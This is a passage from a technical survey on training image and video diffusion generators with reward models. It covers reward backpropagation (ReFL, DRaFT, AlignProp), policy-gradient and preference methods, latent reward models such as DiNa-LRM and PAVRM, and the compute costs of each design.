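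UnifiedReward's cross is correct for its written answers, but the network itself can pass gradients back. In *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) calculated gradients from a later version, UnifiedReward2, back to the frames of a video. The ticks and crosses therefore reflect both what a network can do and how people normally use it.

### ReFL: one late step

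Xu, Liu and colleagues introduced reward feedback learning (ReFL) together with ImageReward in 2023. They first tested when a half-finished image is worth scoring by having the generator predict the clean image in one jump at each of 40 denoising steps, then scoring each prediction. Up to step 15, all scores were low. Between steps 15 and 30, the better images began to stand out, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good images from bad ones.

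The training loop follows from this result:

1. Update the generator with its ordinary training loss on real images, to keep it from drifting too far.
2. Pick a random step between 30 and 40.
3. Start from noise and denoise up to that step without storing anything for backpropagation.
4. Take one more step, this time storing the intermediate values.
5. Predict the clean latent from there, decode it and score the image.
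6. Send the gradient of the score back through the reward model, the decoder and that single step.

ReFL keeps only one term of the sum in the chain rule above. Xu, Liu and colleagues chose the step for that term at random because training only on the final step was very unstable and gave bad results.

### DRaFT: the last K steps

The first version of Clark and colleagues' method, direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT), generates a finished image in 50 steps and sends the gradient back through all of them. The researchers trained only LoRA matrices and used gradient checkpointing, which stores just the latent at the start of each step and recalculates the rest during the backward pass.

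DRaFT-K sends the gradient through only the last K steps, and this shorter chain worked better than the full one. In experiments that trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an aesthetic score, results got worse as K rose above 10, because the gradients grew very large. The chain rule multiplies together a matrix for each step, so small increases can compound. If every step stretched a change by 10%, a change at the start would be more than 100 times larger after 49 further steps. Clipping the gradients helped somewhat, but large K still gave worse results.

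K = 1 (DRaFT-1) gave the best balance of reward and computation. A variant called DRaFT-LV adds noise to the finished image several times, denoises each copy in one step, and sums the gradients. Using two copies made learning about twice as fast as with DRaFT-1 and increased computation by roughly 10%.

This success with the last step contradicts the finding of Xu, Liu and colleagues. DRaFT-1 scored slightly higher than ReFL when Clark and colleagues trained both on HPSv2. The use of LoRA, which limits how far the weights can move, may partly explain the conflicting results, but the two teams' setups also differed in other ways.

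### AlignProp: a random number of steps

*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) quantifies the memory problem. Training Stable Diffusion on one image takes about 20 GB, and storing the intermediate values of 50 denoising steps would raise that to about 1 TB. LoRA cuts the requirement to about 500 GB. Gradient checkpointing reduces it to 15 GB, which fits on a single GPU, but about doubles the computation per training step.

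AlignProp can backpropagate the reward gradient through the whole denoising chain. But when it did so in every update, the generator collapsed within two passes over the data and produced the same image for every prompt. To prevent this, AlignProp backpropagates through only the last K steps, with K chosen at random between 0 and 50 for each update. Early steps then receive a gradient in some updates but not all.

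One experiment supports backpropagating through the early sampling steps as well. Switching off the trained LoRA matrices early in sampling mainly affected what the image showed, while switching them off late mainly affected fine detail. A gradient from only the last few steps therefore has little direct information about whether the generator should have placed a second dog in the scene.

Truncation still changes the early steps because all steps share the same weights, but the early steps get no direct feedback on how they affected the score. Clark and colleagues applied their trained matrices only during the last part of sampling, then only during the first part, and found that both parts contributed to the result. Their largest DRaFT-LV model almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the original generator did so less than half the time.

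### Can early steps get better feedback?

One approach is to score a clean image predicted at an early step. The latent is mostly noise at that point, so many different images could still emerge from it, and the one-step prediction is close to their average. A gradient computed on this blurry average can point in the wrong direction. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang et al., 2026) shows that such gradients have a large bias at noisy steps, and that existing methods often compensate by giving those steps little weight.

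Lee and colleagues instead let the generator finish the image, took the gradient of the score with respect to that image, and used it to guide all the denoising steps, weighting the noisy ones more heavily than before. This avoids both the blur and the long product of matrices, but it doesn't account for how the remaining steps would transform a change. Rewards rose substantially faster on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium, and the trade-off between higher reward and drift from the original model was competitive.

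In *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, Wang, Niu and colleagues identify the same two obstacles for current generators: the memory needed for the full generation path, and gradients that grow as they travel back along it. They describe methods such as LeapAlign that generate the image normally but send the gradient back along a much shorter path. Distilled generators also ease both problems, because their full path is short. The fast version of Qwen-Image-2.0, for example, needs only four steps.

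### Z-Reward as a training signal

Jin and colleagues used Z-Reward's 9B student in a ReFL-style method that also reaches earlier denoising steps. The student outputs an expected grade for each of four quality dimensions. A formula combines these grades into one reward, and the reward's gradient flows back through the student and the denoising process to the generator.

All four grades rose over 10,000 training iterations. Realism and aesthetics improved fastest at first, while alignment and plausibility rose more gradually. Jin and colleagues attribute the slower rise to the fact that alignment and plausibility depend on correct content and structure. Weaker gradients at the early generation steps, which decide much of the content, could also slow the rise.

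Professional annotators then compared images from the trained generator with images from the same generator before training on 400 held-out prompts, without knowing which was which. The net preference for the trained generator, meaning the share of prompts where its image was judged better minus the share where it was judged worse, was 41.3%. If 20% were ties, for example, it would have won about 61% and lost about 19%.

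This is good evidence that expected grades can train a generator by backpropagation, because people, rather than Z-Reward itself, judged the results. The test didn't include a generator trained with another reward model, or one trained with Z-Reward through a policy-gradient method, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from Z-Reward's accuracy and how much from using its gradients.

### Frozen VLMs and video generators

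Backpropagating from the reward to the generator takes much more memory for video than for images. Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* that backpropagating through the decoder for all frames often exhausts GPU memory. They also found that VideoReward's scores fluctuate sharply on partly denoised videos, which restricts pixel-based training to the last denoising steps. They instead score the latents directly and skip the decoder.

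*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) keeps the decoder and sends gradients through a frozen, general-purpose VLM, so it needs no trained reward model or preference data. The generator is Wan2.1-1.3B and the VLM is Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A language model breaks each caption into questions about text alignment, physics and visual quality. The VLM then writes a reference answer and an explanation for each question in advance. For physics and visual quality, it bases these on a real video with the same caption, and the team keeps only examples where all the answers are "yes".

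During training, the reward is the average log-probability that the frozen VLM assigns to this prepared text given the generated video. For questions about physics and quality, the input also includes the real video. The VLM samples nothing while scoring the video, so the gradient isn't missing a term as it is with sampled reasoning. The prepared explanation stays fixed, and training makes the video fit it better.

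Memory was the main engineering problem. The team trained a lighter decoder, which used 24.3% less memory for decoding, and showed the VLM only 10 of each video's 49 frames. They also used checkpointing and sent the gradient back through only the last K denoising steps. On VBench-2.0, an automated benchmark of video quality and prompt following, the results were:

| Training of Wan2.1-1.3B | Overall score |
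|---|---|
| None | 52.99 |
| Backpropagation from PickScore | 49.62 |
| Backpropagation from VideoReward | 53.55 |
| Backpropagation from a frozen VLM, one yes/no question | 53.70 |
| Backpropagation from a frozen VLM, many questions with explanations | 55.38 |
| Flow-DPO | 50.27 |
| Flow-GRPO | 50.64 |

Each figure comes from the method's best checkpoint. The full method averaged 55.44 over three runs, with a spread of 0.26, which is much smaller than its lead. Its selected checkpoint took about 3.2 times as many GPU-hours as the VideoReward version, and performance collapsed after about 3,000 steps.

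The score fell to 53.30 without explanations and to 52.47 with explanations shuffled between questions, so their content mattered. The method also gave no clear improvement without matching real videos. It requires captioned videos instead of preference data.

Sixteen people also compared how well videos from the trained and original generators matched 200 prompts. They preferred the trained generator's video in 29% of cases and the original's in 17%, and called the other 54% ties. This supports the claim that training improved the generator, but the participants did not rank the methods in the table.

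Gradients can also change a single output without training the generator. *NoisEasier* (2026) adjusts a video generator's noise for each prompt, using gradients from HPSv2, ImageReward and the video–text model ViCLIP. The chain is the same, except that it ends at the noise instead of the weights. Clark and colleagues point out that DOODL, an earlier image method of this kind, was much slower to use than a trained generator because it repeated the optimisation for every prompt.

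### Policy gradients: DDPO and Flow-GRPO

A reward without a gradient can still train a generator. DDPO, a policy-gradient method from 2023, treats denoising as a series of decisions. As *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the state is the prompt and the current latent, the action is the choice of the next latent, and the reward is zero until the image is finished.

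The sampler must make these choices at random. At each step, the generator computes a mean m_θ for the next latent and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_k. The log-probability of the latent that it actually drew is

log π_θ(z_{k−1} | z_k, c) = −‖z_{k−1} − m_θ(z_k, c)‖² / (2σ_k²) + constant

If A is the image's advantage, the update follows

A · Σ_k ∂ log π_θ(z_{k−1} | z_k, c) / ∂θ

Training moves each mean towards the latent that the sampler drew when A is positive, making similar choices more likely, and away from it when A is negative. The reward affects training only through A, so it could come from a head, a written grade, a win rate or a program that counts objects.

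Flow-matching generators normally have no random choices after the initial noise, so this formula doesn't apply to them directly. Flow-GRPO adds noise at each step and adjusts the sampler to compensate. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports that Flow-GRPO raised accuracy on GenEval from 63% to 95%.

Policy-gradient methods gain this flexibility but get less information from the reward. In a latent with 262,000 numbers, backpropagation gives a direction for every one of them, while a policy gradient estimates a direction from how the score varied with random noise. Clark and colleagues found DRaFT more than 200 times faster than DDPO at raising an aesthetic score. Hugging Face's AlignProp documentation page, *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, puts the advantage over DDPO at 25 times. The ratio depends on the reward and the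 implementation, and neither figure is a comparison with newer methods.

Policy gradients also have an advantage in principle. Lee and colleagues show that the policy-gradient estimate, which is based on finished images, is unbiased, whereas gradients from one-step predictions are less noisy but biased. More samples reduce the noise in the policy gradient but don't remove the bias in the one-step gradients.

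Standard Flow-GRPO gives every step in generating an image the same advantage, even if only one step caused a flaw. Some papers, including one by Yan and colleagues, call this "backpropagating" the reward, but it only copies a number to each step and involves no derivative of the score. Newer versions try to divide the credit among steps. TreeGRPO, for example, branches from a shared latent and compares the scores of the resulting images, so differences in score reflect decisions made after the branch. Liu and colleagues report that this made training 2.4 times faster.

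TVRL, by Wang, Qian and colleagues, starts with ordinary GRPO for videos, then uses the size of the reward's gradient at each part of the video to decide where the update should be strongest. If a question concerns a grand piano, the region showing the piano can receive most of the update. TVRL uses the gradient only for this weighting and never passes it through the decoder or the generator, which avoids the longest part of the backpropagation chain.

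They tested it on HunyuanVideo-1.5, which scored 54.09 on VBench-2.0 before training:

| Reward | Ordinary GRPO | With gradient-based weighting |
|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 54.18 | 55.54 |
| VideoScore2 | 54.66 | 55.99 |
| UnifiedReward2 | 54.82 | 56.67 |
| Frozen Qwen3.5-9B | 54.54 | 57.69 |

Each row uses the same reward model in both columns, so this is a better test of the value of gradients than the comparison in *Diffusion-DRF*, where the feedback changes along with the training method. Ordinary GRPO scored slightly higher than the untrained model here, which suggests that the poor Flow-GRPO result on Wan2.1 doesn't apply to policy gradients in general.

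### DiffusionNFT and preference pairs

DiffusionNFT needs neither a gradient from the reward nor probabilities for the sampler's steps. It generates images, converts each score to a value R between 0 and 1, and then returns to ordinary flow-matching training on the finished latents, where the target is the true velocity v. Its loss uses two mixtures of the current prediction v_θ and the prediction v_old of the generator that made the images:

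L = R · ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − R) · ‖v⁻ − v‖²

v⁺ = (1 − β) v_old + β v_θ

v⁻ = (1 + β) v_old − β v_θ

At the start of an update, v_θ equals v_old, and the derivative of the loss with respect to v_θ is 2β(2R − 1)(v_old − v). The update therefore moves the generator towards reproducing images with R above 0.5 and away from those with R below 0.5. Lee and colleagues interpret the method as a form of reward-weighted regression. The sampler can be deterministic, because training uses only the finished images and their scores.

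Direct preference optimization (DPO) asks even less of the reward, since it needs only to know which of two images is better. In its diffusion version, training adds noise to both images and measures how well the generator denoises them compared with a frozen copy of the original. If e_w is the generator's squared error on the winner minus the copy's error, and e_l is the same difference for the loser, the loss is

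L = −log σ( −β(e_w − e_l) )

The pairwise preference loss falls when the generator gets better at denoising the preferred output relative to the rejected one. The preference label can come from a person, a scalar model or a written verdict, and the reward model doesn't need to run during training if the labeled pairs already exist. But fixed pairs grow less relevant as the generator improves, and the label doesn't record how much better the preferred output was.

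Best-of-n selection only requires identifying the best image in a group. A developer can also use the chosen images as training data or pair them with the worst images for DPO.

### What each route asks of the reward

| Route | Required from the reward model | Must its weights be available? |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp | A derivative with respect to the image | Yes |
| TVRL | A score for each video and a derivative with respect to its frames | Yes |
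| DDPO, Flow-GRPO | A score for each finished image | No |
| DiffusionNFT | A score for each finished image, rescaled to between 0 and 1 | No |
| DPO | The better image in each pair | No |
| Best-of-n selection | The best image in each group | No |

A developer who sends images to a commercial VLM such as Gemini and gets only text back can't calculate a gradient with respect to the image, regardless of how the model works internally. If the provider also returns token probabilities, the developer can compute finer scores but still can't calculate that gradient.

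When a reward model doesn't provide gradients, a developer can train a differentiable substitute on its scores, as *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes. Z-Reward's student is such a substitute for its reasoning teacher. The substitute has to be accurate on the images the generator will produce during training, as well as on those the substitute learned from, because the generator follows the substitute's gradient even where that gradient is wrong.

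## Can the reward be computed without decoding to pixels?

The reward can be computed without decoding to pixels if the reward model works directly on the generator's latents. A CLIP model or a VLM needs pixels, so every score requires a pass through the VAE decoder, and reward backpropagation must also send the gradient back through the decoder. Several recent reward models avoid this by reusing part of the generator to score the latents. This saves a lot of memory on video and lets a developer score an output before the generator has finished it.

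### Why the decoder is a bottleneck

*Euphonium* (Zhong, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses a video VAE in which each latent position represents 8 by 8 pixels across 4 frames, or 256 pixels. Sending a gradient through the decoder requires the GPU to store the decoder's activations, the intermediate values each layer produces, for every frame.

A clip of 81 frames at 1280 by 720 has about 75 million pixels. If a decoder layer at full resolution produces 100 numbers per pixel and each takes two bytes, its output takes up about 15 GB. The outputs of five or six such layers would fill an 80 GB GPU, without counting the generator or the reward model.

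One workaround is to decode and score only the first frame, which can't show motion. Another is to estimate the gradient without backpropagation. The developer nudges the latent x a small distance s in a random direction z, then finishes, decodes and scores both versions:

g ≈ z · ( F(x + sz) − F(x − sz) ) / 2s

Here F is the whole process from latent to score. Zhong and colleagues tried this with one random direction per step, and their videos collapsed into blocky noise. A single direction gives almost no information about a latent with so many dimensions. Averaging over ten or more directions would require decoding and scoring dozens of videos at every step.

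Pixel-based training is also limited to the last few denoising steps, because VideoReward scores half-denoised videos unreliably (see the previous section). Mi and colleagues point out that the generator has already determined most of the structure and motion by then.

### Reusing the generator's network

A generator's denoiser already takes a noisy latent, a time and a prompt as input. A developer can turn it into a reward model by keeping some of its layers and replacing the velocity output with a small scoring head. The gradient then passes from the score to the latent without decoding or resizing.

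In 2025, Zhang, Da and colleagues computed rewards for images without decoding to pixels, using their latent reward model (LRM). Mi and colleagues credit LRM with pioneering this approach. LRM scores half-finished images, so a developer can train the generator on preferences between individual denoising steps. It is much weaker at scoring finished images in general. Liu, Yang and colleagues tested two versions, and each predicted only about 62% of human choices on average across four test sets.

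Their own diffusion-native latent reward model, DiNa-LRM, reached 72% with the same generator, Stable Diffusion XL, as its backbone. More than half of that improvement comes from the HPDv3 test set. DiNa-LRM learned from HPDv3's training pairs, so this training data may explain part of its lead.

### DiNa-LRM: more noise, less certainty

The main version of DiNa-LRM uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a generator with about 2 billion parameters. It scores an image in five steps:

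1. Mix the clean latent with random noise at level t, as in flow-matching training.
2. Pass the result, the noise level t and the prompt through the generator's first 12 transformer blocks, and collect image and text features from blocks 4, 8 and 12.
3. Rescale and shift these features according to t, then merge them.
4. Let four learned vectors, called queries, gather information from the image and text features through cross-attention, and then from the image features again.
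5. Average the four queries and convert the result to a score with an MLP.

Liu, Yang and colleagues trained the model on about 800,000 HPDv3 pairs. For each pair, they drew a random timestep t and added the same noise to both images. The text encoders and the VAE work as usual, and training updates only the head and a set of LoRA matrices in the backbone.

Noise hides some of the differences that led people to prefer one image, so the model should be less certain about noisier pairs. The Thurstone formula from the section on scalar models divides the score gap by √(2u²) before converting it to a probability. DiNa-LRM lets u grow with the noise level:

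u(t)² = k t² + u₀²

The team set k = 2 and the base deviation u₀ = 0.1. With no noise, u² is 0.01 and the denominator is 0.14. At t = 0.4, u² is 2 × 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.33 and the denominator is 0.81. The same score gap of 0.5 then represents very different levels of confidence:

| Noise level t | Denominator | Probability for a gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 99.98% |
| 0.4 | 0.81 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 1.61 | 62% |

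The training loss is 1 − √P, where P is the probability the model gives to the human choice. If the model scores the rejected output 0.5 higher than the preferred one, the loss is 0.99 without noise but 0.48 at t = 0.4. The loss cannot exceed 1, which also limits the influence of a mislabelled pair.

The network receives t as an input, so it can learn to spread its scores further apart as the noise increases. The average gap between preferred and rejected images was 0.27 at t = 0.01, 0.93 at t = 0.4 and 1.41 at t = 0.8. Under the formula, these gaps correspond to probabilities of 97%, 87% and 81%. A developer should therefore compare candidates only at the same noise level.

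Training at many noise levels improved accuracy more than the growing variance did. A version trained only on clean latents predicted 74.4% of choices on HPDv3 but 59.2% on the older HPD v2. Training at random noise levels with a constant variance raised these figures to 75.1% and 78.7%. Letting the variance grow then raised average accuracy over four test sets by less than one point.

DiNa-LRM works best when it adds noise even to finished images. Accuracy peaked at noise levels (t) between 0.3 and 0.7, and the default is 0.4. The noise makes the score slightly random but seldom changes which image in a pair scores higher. In a test that scored 1,000 pairs ten times each at t = 0.4, the less common order appeared in 2.3% of runs on average. DiNa-LRM can also combine features from noise levels 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 before computing one score. This raised average accuracy by one point but requires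 three passes through the backbone.

For one ReFL training step on a 1024 by 1024 image, DiNa-LRM needed 51.4% less peak memory than HPSv3 and 71.1% fewer operations to calculate the reward. Some of these savings must come from its smaller network, since HPSv3 uses a VLM with 7 billion parameters. DiNa-LRM is also two to three points less accurate than HPSv3 on average. Even so, training with DiNa-LRM as the reward raised PickScore faster over 150 steps than training with HPSv3. Neither run used PickScore as its reward, and the comparison did not include human ratings.

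### PAVRM and PRFL: feedback at any denoising step

Mi and colleagues first tested whether a video generator's features contain information about motion quality. They froze Wan2.1, which has 14 billion parameters and 40 transformer blocks, averaged its features over each clip, and trained a small MLP to separate good motion from bad. The MLP classified 78.8% of test clips correctly with features from any block from the eighth to the fortieth. VideoReward also reached 78.8%, using the cut-off that worked best on the test set.

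The team built their process-aware video reward model, PAVRM, from the first eight blocks because later blocks added nothing. Fine-tuning these blocks on latents with random amounts of noise raised accuracy to 85.5% in the best noise range. The final model, which replaces the simple average with a learned query, has a mean accuracy of 84.2% over all noise levels. With about 400 test clips, the standard error is nearly two points.

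PAVRM learns from judgements of single videos. The team used Wan2.1 to generate a new clip from the first frame and caption of each of 31,000 portrait videos. Annotators checked whether the movement was physically plausible and whether people or objects became deformed. A clip passed if it was fully acceptable on both counts and failed if it was unacceptable on both. The team discarded everything in between, which left about 24,000 clips. The accuracy figures therefore cover only clear successes and failures, and PAVRM may do worse on borderline clips.

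With y = 1 for a pass and y = 0 for a fail, the loss is

L = −y log σ(r) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(r))

With this loss, a score of 0 means a 50% chance of passing, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix a zero point. A model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on random pairs of one passing and one failing clip was almost equally accurate on average.

The training method that uses PAVRM is called process reward feedback learning (PRFL). Like ReFL, it denoises up to a random step, sends the gradient back through that single step, and alternates these updates with ordinary training on real data. But PRFL can stop at any of the 40 steps, and PAVRM scores the noisy latent directly, so there is no clean image to predict or decode. The team compared the cost with pixel-based ReFL:

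| Reward | Frames scored | Peak memory | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, whole clip | 81 | Out of memory | – |
| Pixels, first frame only | 1 | 55.5 GB | 72.4 s |
| PRFL | 81 | 66.8 GB | 51.1 s |

PRFL uses more memory than the first-frame method, but it scores the whole clip and trains 1.4 times faster. Some of the speedup probably comes from stopping at a random step, which takes about half of the 40 steps on average, whereas a pixel-based scorer needs an almost finished video.

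Rewarding the generator throughout denoising also gave the best results. The original generator had an average benchmark score of 81.0. Training separate generators with rewards from only the first, middle or last third of denoising raised the average to 82.3, 87.0 and 85.0 respectively, while using rewards from all stages raised it to 89.6. This average includes PAVRM's own scores, but in a study with 25 prompts, 30 people also preferred PRFL's videos to those from three other training methods.

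This is good evidence that PRFL improves the generator. It doesn't show that a latent reward is better than a good pixel-based video reward, because the pixel-based ReFL in the comparison applied PickScore, an image model, to the first frame.

### DiT-Reward: a generator against a VLM

DiNa-LRM and HPSv3 differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't settle whether a generator makes as good a backbone as a VLM. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a diffusion transformer (DiT) with about 8 billion parameters, on the same data mix as HPSv3 with the Bradley–Terry loss. The model averages the image features from four layers and feeds them to an MLP. It adds almost no noise to the latent (t = 0.005), so it scores nearly finished images.

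Yang and colleagues report that it beats HPSv3 on all four of their test sets, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. The largest lead, on Pick-a-Pic, depends on their measuring HPSv3 at 65.1%. Ma and colleagues reported 72.8% for HPSv3, which would put HPSv3 ahead. The two backbones therefore seem about equally accurate.

DiT-Reward improved with a larger generator, as the same recipe reached 71.5% on HPDv3 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 77.6% with the Large version. Liu, Yang and colleagues saw no such benefit when they moved DiNa-LRM to generators with 7 and 12 billion parameters, but they used only the first 16 or 19 layers of those networks. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a probe on a single frozen layer was 58.7% accurate at the start of the network and 72.0% accurate about two thirds of the way through. Using only early layers may therefore have left out the most useful features, as the DiNa-LRM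 team also suspect.

DiT-Reward is fast only when it receives latents. On 512 by 512 images, the measurements were:

| Reward model | Input | Time per image | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Pixels | 89 ms | 16.0 GB |
| DiT-Reward | Latents | 54 ms | 16.1 GB |
| DiT-Reward | Pixels | 154 ms | 27.2 GB |

Yang and colleagues also used DiT-Reward and HPSv3 to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with Flow-GRPO. Flow-GRPO needs no gradient from the reward, but scoring latents still avoids the decoding step. GPT-5 rated the resulting images on a scale from 1 to 10. Averaged over the training run, the generator scored 7.41 with DiT-Reward and 7.18 with HPSv3, compared with 7.29 before training. Gemini 3 Flash also favoured DiT-Reward. Both judges rated its images as more realistic and detailed but slightly less faithful to the prompt, perhaps because its scoring head receives only image features.

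### Reward Lightning: sharing a network with distillation

Distillation teaches a generator to produce a video in a few steps instead of dozens. One method trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish real videos from generated ones, and trains the generator to produce videos that the discriminator classifies as real. *Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with reward training. A network based on the generator Wan2.2 extracts features from noisy latents and feeds them to two heads, one for the reward and one for the discriminator, and the generator being distilled learns from both.

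The reward model trained on 64,390 video pairs. Some are easy, such as a real video against a generated one, and a model could learn to separate these from superficial clues. Cheng and colleagues therefore limit the score gap that easy pairs can contribute:

L_easy = −log σ( min(r_w − r_l, μ) )

Here μ is a running average of the gaps on harder pairs. Once an easy pair's gap exceeds μ, the pair stops affecting the weights. The training data also includes blurry videos made in one to four steps, since the reward model must score such videos during distillation.

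With ties excluded, the model predicted 86.6% of human choices on VideoGen-RewardBench, compared with 73.6% for VideoReward. In generator training, it used 13% less memory and 29% less time than VideoReward, even though it scored at least 81 frames at 1280 by 720 and VideoReward scored only one frame at a lower resolution.

Sharing the network also made the two training signals more compatible. The cosine similarity between the reward gradient and the distillation gradient, which is negative when they push the generator in opposing directions, was −0.14 with a pixel reward, −0.06 with a separate latent reward, and +0.41 with the shared network. Moving to latents alone therefore removed only part of the conflict. The discriminator head starts as a copy of the reward head, so some of the agreement may arise because the two heads measure similar things.

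One detail doesn't work as described. The reward is supposed to count less while the generated videos are still easy to recognise, so its weight is

λ = exp( −max(0, L_D − 0.5)² )

where L_D is the discriminator's loss. But that loss is close to 0 when the discriminator recognises generated videos easily, which gives the full weight of 1. It is 1 when the discriminator can't tell them apart, which lowers the weight to 0.78. The weighting still beat a constant weight of 1 in the team's test. A discriminator that has only just started training can have a loss well above 1, so the formula may help by holding the reward back at the beginning.

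### Steering the sampler

A latent reward can also guide a video during generation if the sampler applies the reward's gradient to the noisy latent. Liu, Liu and colleagues call this method Flow-NRG and used it to compare different weights for VideoReward's three quality dimensions.

Zhong and colleagues use the same idea during policy-gradient training, to help the generator find good videos to learn from. Each sampling step becomes

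z_{k−1} = (usual step from z_k) + λ Δt · ∂r/∂z_k

One reward model uses eight layers of the generator HunyuanVideo, so steering generation with it adds only 2.4% to the time per step and 8.5% to peak memory. The generator learns to imitate the steered samples during training and no longer needs the reward model afterwards.

On VBench-2.0, the full method scored 54.2, compared with 53.6 without steering and 51.1 for the original generator. Making the steering strength λ ten times larger lowered the score to 52.9. Steering through the whole process gave 53.6, the same as without steering, while restricting it to the second half gave the full benefit. The team found that early steering disrupted the video's structure and motion. PRFL likewise gained least from rewards in the first third of denoising.

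### What latent scoring gives up

A latent reward model works only with the VAE it was built for. Cheng and colleagues point out that a pixel-based model can score the decoded output of any generator, but different VAEs represent the same video in incompatible ways. Generators that share a latent space can share a reward model. For example, DiNa-LRM's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium version also improved Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. For a generator with a different VAE, a developer has to either decode the output and encode it again, which loses the efficiency gained by skipping decoding, or train a new reward model. The human labels can be reused because the new VAE can encode the same images or videos.

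A reward model can also overfit to one generator's style. Mi and colleagues trained a version of PAVRM on Wan2.1 videos and tested it on clips from HunyuanVideo and Veo 3. It was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 85.6% for a version trained on clips from those two generators. The Wan2.1 version was right 81% of the time at high noise and 70% at low noise. Mi and colleagues suggest that noise hides each generator's characteristic textures but leaves large structural errors detectable.

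Latent scoring may miss flaws visible only in pixels. Liu, Yang and colleagues warn that training can amplify such artefacts, and suggest adding a light pixel-based penalty. Zhong and colleagues combine their latent reward with a pixel-based score for the finished video. Removing the pixel score from the advantages lowered their VBench-2.0 result from 54.2 to 53.6, while removing the latent score lowered it to 54.0. They attribute the larger drop to fine detail that the latent model misses. However, the differences are small and they report no repeated runs.

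Finally, these models assume that a judgement of a finished output also applies to its noisy versions. Mi and colleagues justify this by noting that each noisy latent lies on a straight line between the finished video and the noise. But a very noisy latent is compatible with many finished videos, some good and some bad. If 70% of them would pass, the model can at best learn to predict a 70% chance of success. DiNa-LRM includes this uncertainty in its formula through a variance that grows with the noise.

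PAVRM could have learned partly which prompts and starting images tend to produce bad motion, which would not help it choose between two clips made from the same input. The team made only one clip for each prompt and starting image, and PAVRM was right on 83.4% of clips both when the noise level was below 0.2 and when it was above 0.8, where most of the detail is gone. The improvement in generators trained with PRFL suggests that PAVRM learned more than this, but testing it on several clips per input would show how much.

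## What does each design cost to run?

The cost of scoring depends on the size of the reward model, the number of tokens that go in and come out, and the number of calls. Training by reward backpropagation also takes extra memory for the gradient. A transformer with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations per token, which gives a rough estimate:

operations ≈ calls × 2P × (input tokens + output tokens)

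This estimate leaves out the vision encoder and the part of attention that grows with input length. It implies that the 26B version of RewardDance needs 26 times as many operations per comparison as the 1B version.

Most input tokens come from images. Jin and colleagues count about 1,024 tokens per image, and VideoReward processes 1,280 for a five-second clip. A reference image adds as many tokens as the image it is compared with.

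### The bill for 16,000 images

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts with 16 images each, at 1,024 tokens per image. A pointwise model takes one call per image. A pairwise model can take one call per pair, and n images form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. The last column assumes 750 tokens of reasoning per call, about the average for the 9B reasoning models of Jin and colleagues. Without reasoning, each call produces one token, so the pointwise job produces 16,000 tokens.

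| Method | Calls per prompt | Calls in total | Image tokens in | Tokens out, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | n | 16,000 | 16 million | 12 million |
| One fixed reference | n | 16,000 | 33 million | 12 million |
| Knockout tournament | n − 1 | 15,000 | 31 million | 11 million |
| Four opponents per image | 2n | 32,000 | 66 million | 24 million |
| Every pair, one order | n(n − 1)/2 | 120,000 | 246 million | 90 million |
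| Every pair, both orders | n(n − 1) | 240,000 | 492 million | 180 million |

With 32 images per prompt, the pointwise bill doubles, but the number of pairs rises from 120 to 496.

Tournaments with fewer comparisons provide less information. A knockout finds a winner, which is enough for best-of-n selection, though one wrong verdict can eliminate the best image. DPO needs the best and the worst image, and finding both takes 3n/2 − 2 comparisons, or 22 for 16 images. Eight comparisons split the images into winners and losers, seven more find the best winner, and another seven find the worst loser. Policy-gradient training needs a reward for every image. Comparing each image with four others gives it a win rate that can serve as the reward, but that rate can take only five values.

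A fixed reference brings the count back to 16,000 calls per pass, but choosing the reference takes additional calls. Wu and colleagues choose theirs by tournament, and comparing every pair among 16 candidates for each prompt takes 120,000 calls before training begins. This saves calls if training returns to the same prompts. Ten passes would take 280,000 calls, including the initial tournament, compared with 1.2 million for a full tournament in every pass.

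Splitting a judgement into several questions also multiplies the calls. Z-Reward scores one quality dimension at a time, so scoring all four takes 64,000 calls. AutoRubric-T2I checks about 20 rules per image. With a separate call for each rule, the job takes 320,000 calls, more than comparing every pair in both orders.

### Why output tokens are slower than input tokens

A GPU can process all of a VLM's input tokens in parallel because they are available from the start. It has to generate output tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it. For every new token, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory again, which takes longer than the arithmetic.

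A 9B model takes up 18 GB at two bytes per weight. An A100 GPU can read roughly 2,000 GB from memory and perform roughly 200 trillion operations per second. Processing 1,024 input tokens takes about 18 trillion operations, or 0.09 seconds. Each further output token requires reading all the weights again, which takes at least 18/2,000 = 0.009 seconds, so 750 tokens of reasoning take nearly 7 seconds. The reasoning adds only 73% to the number of operations, but scoring takes more than 70 times as long.

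Batching recovers much of this loss, because the GPU can fetch the weights once and use them for many images. If the model judges one image at a time, generating the 12 million reasoning tokens in the pointwise budget takes at least 30 hours. If it judges 50 at a time, the minimum falls to 36 minutes. The actual time is longer because the GPU must also store and fetch attention data for every unfinished response.

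### Measured times, and the bottleneck for images

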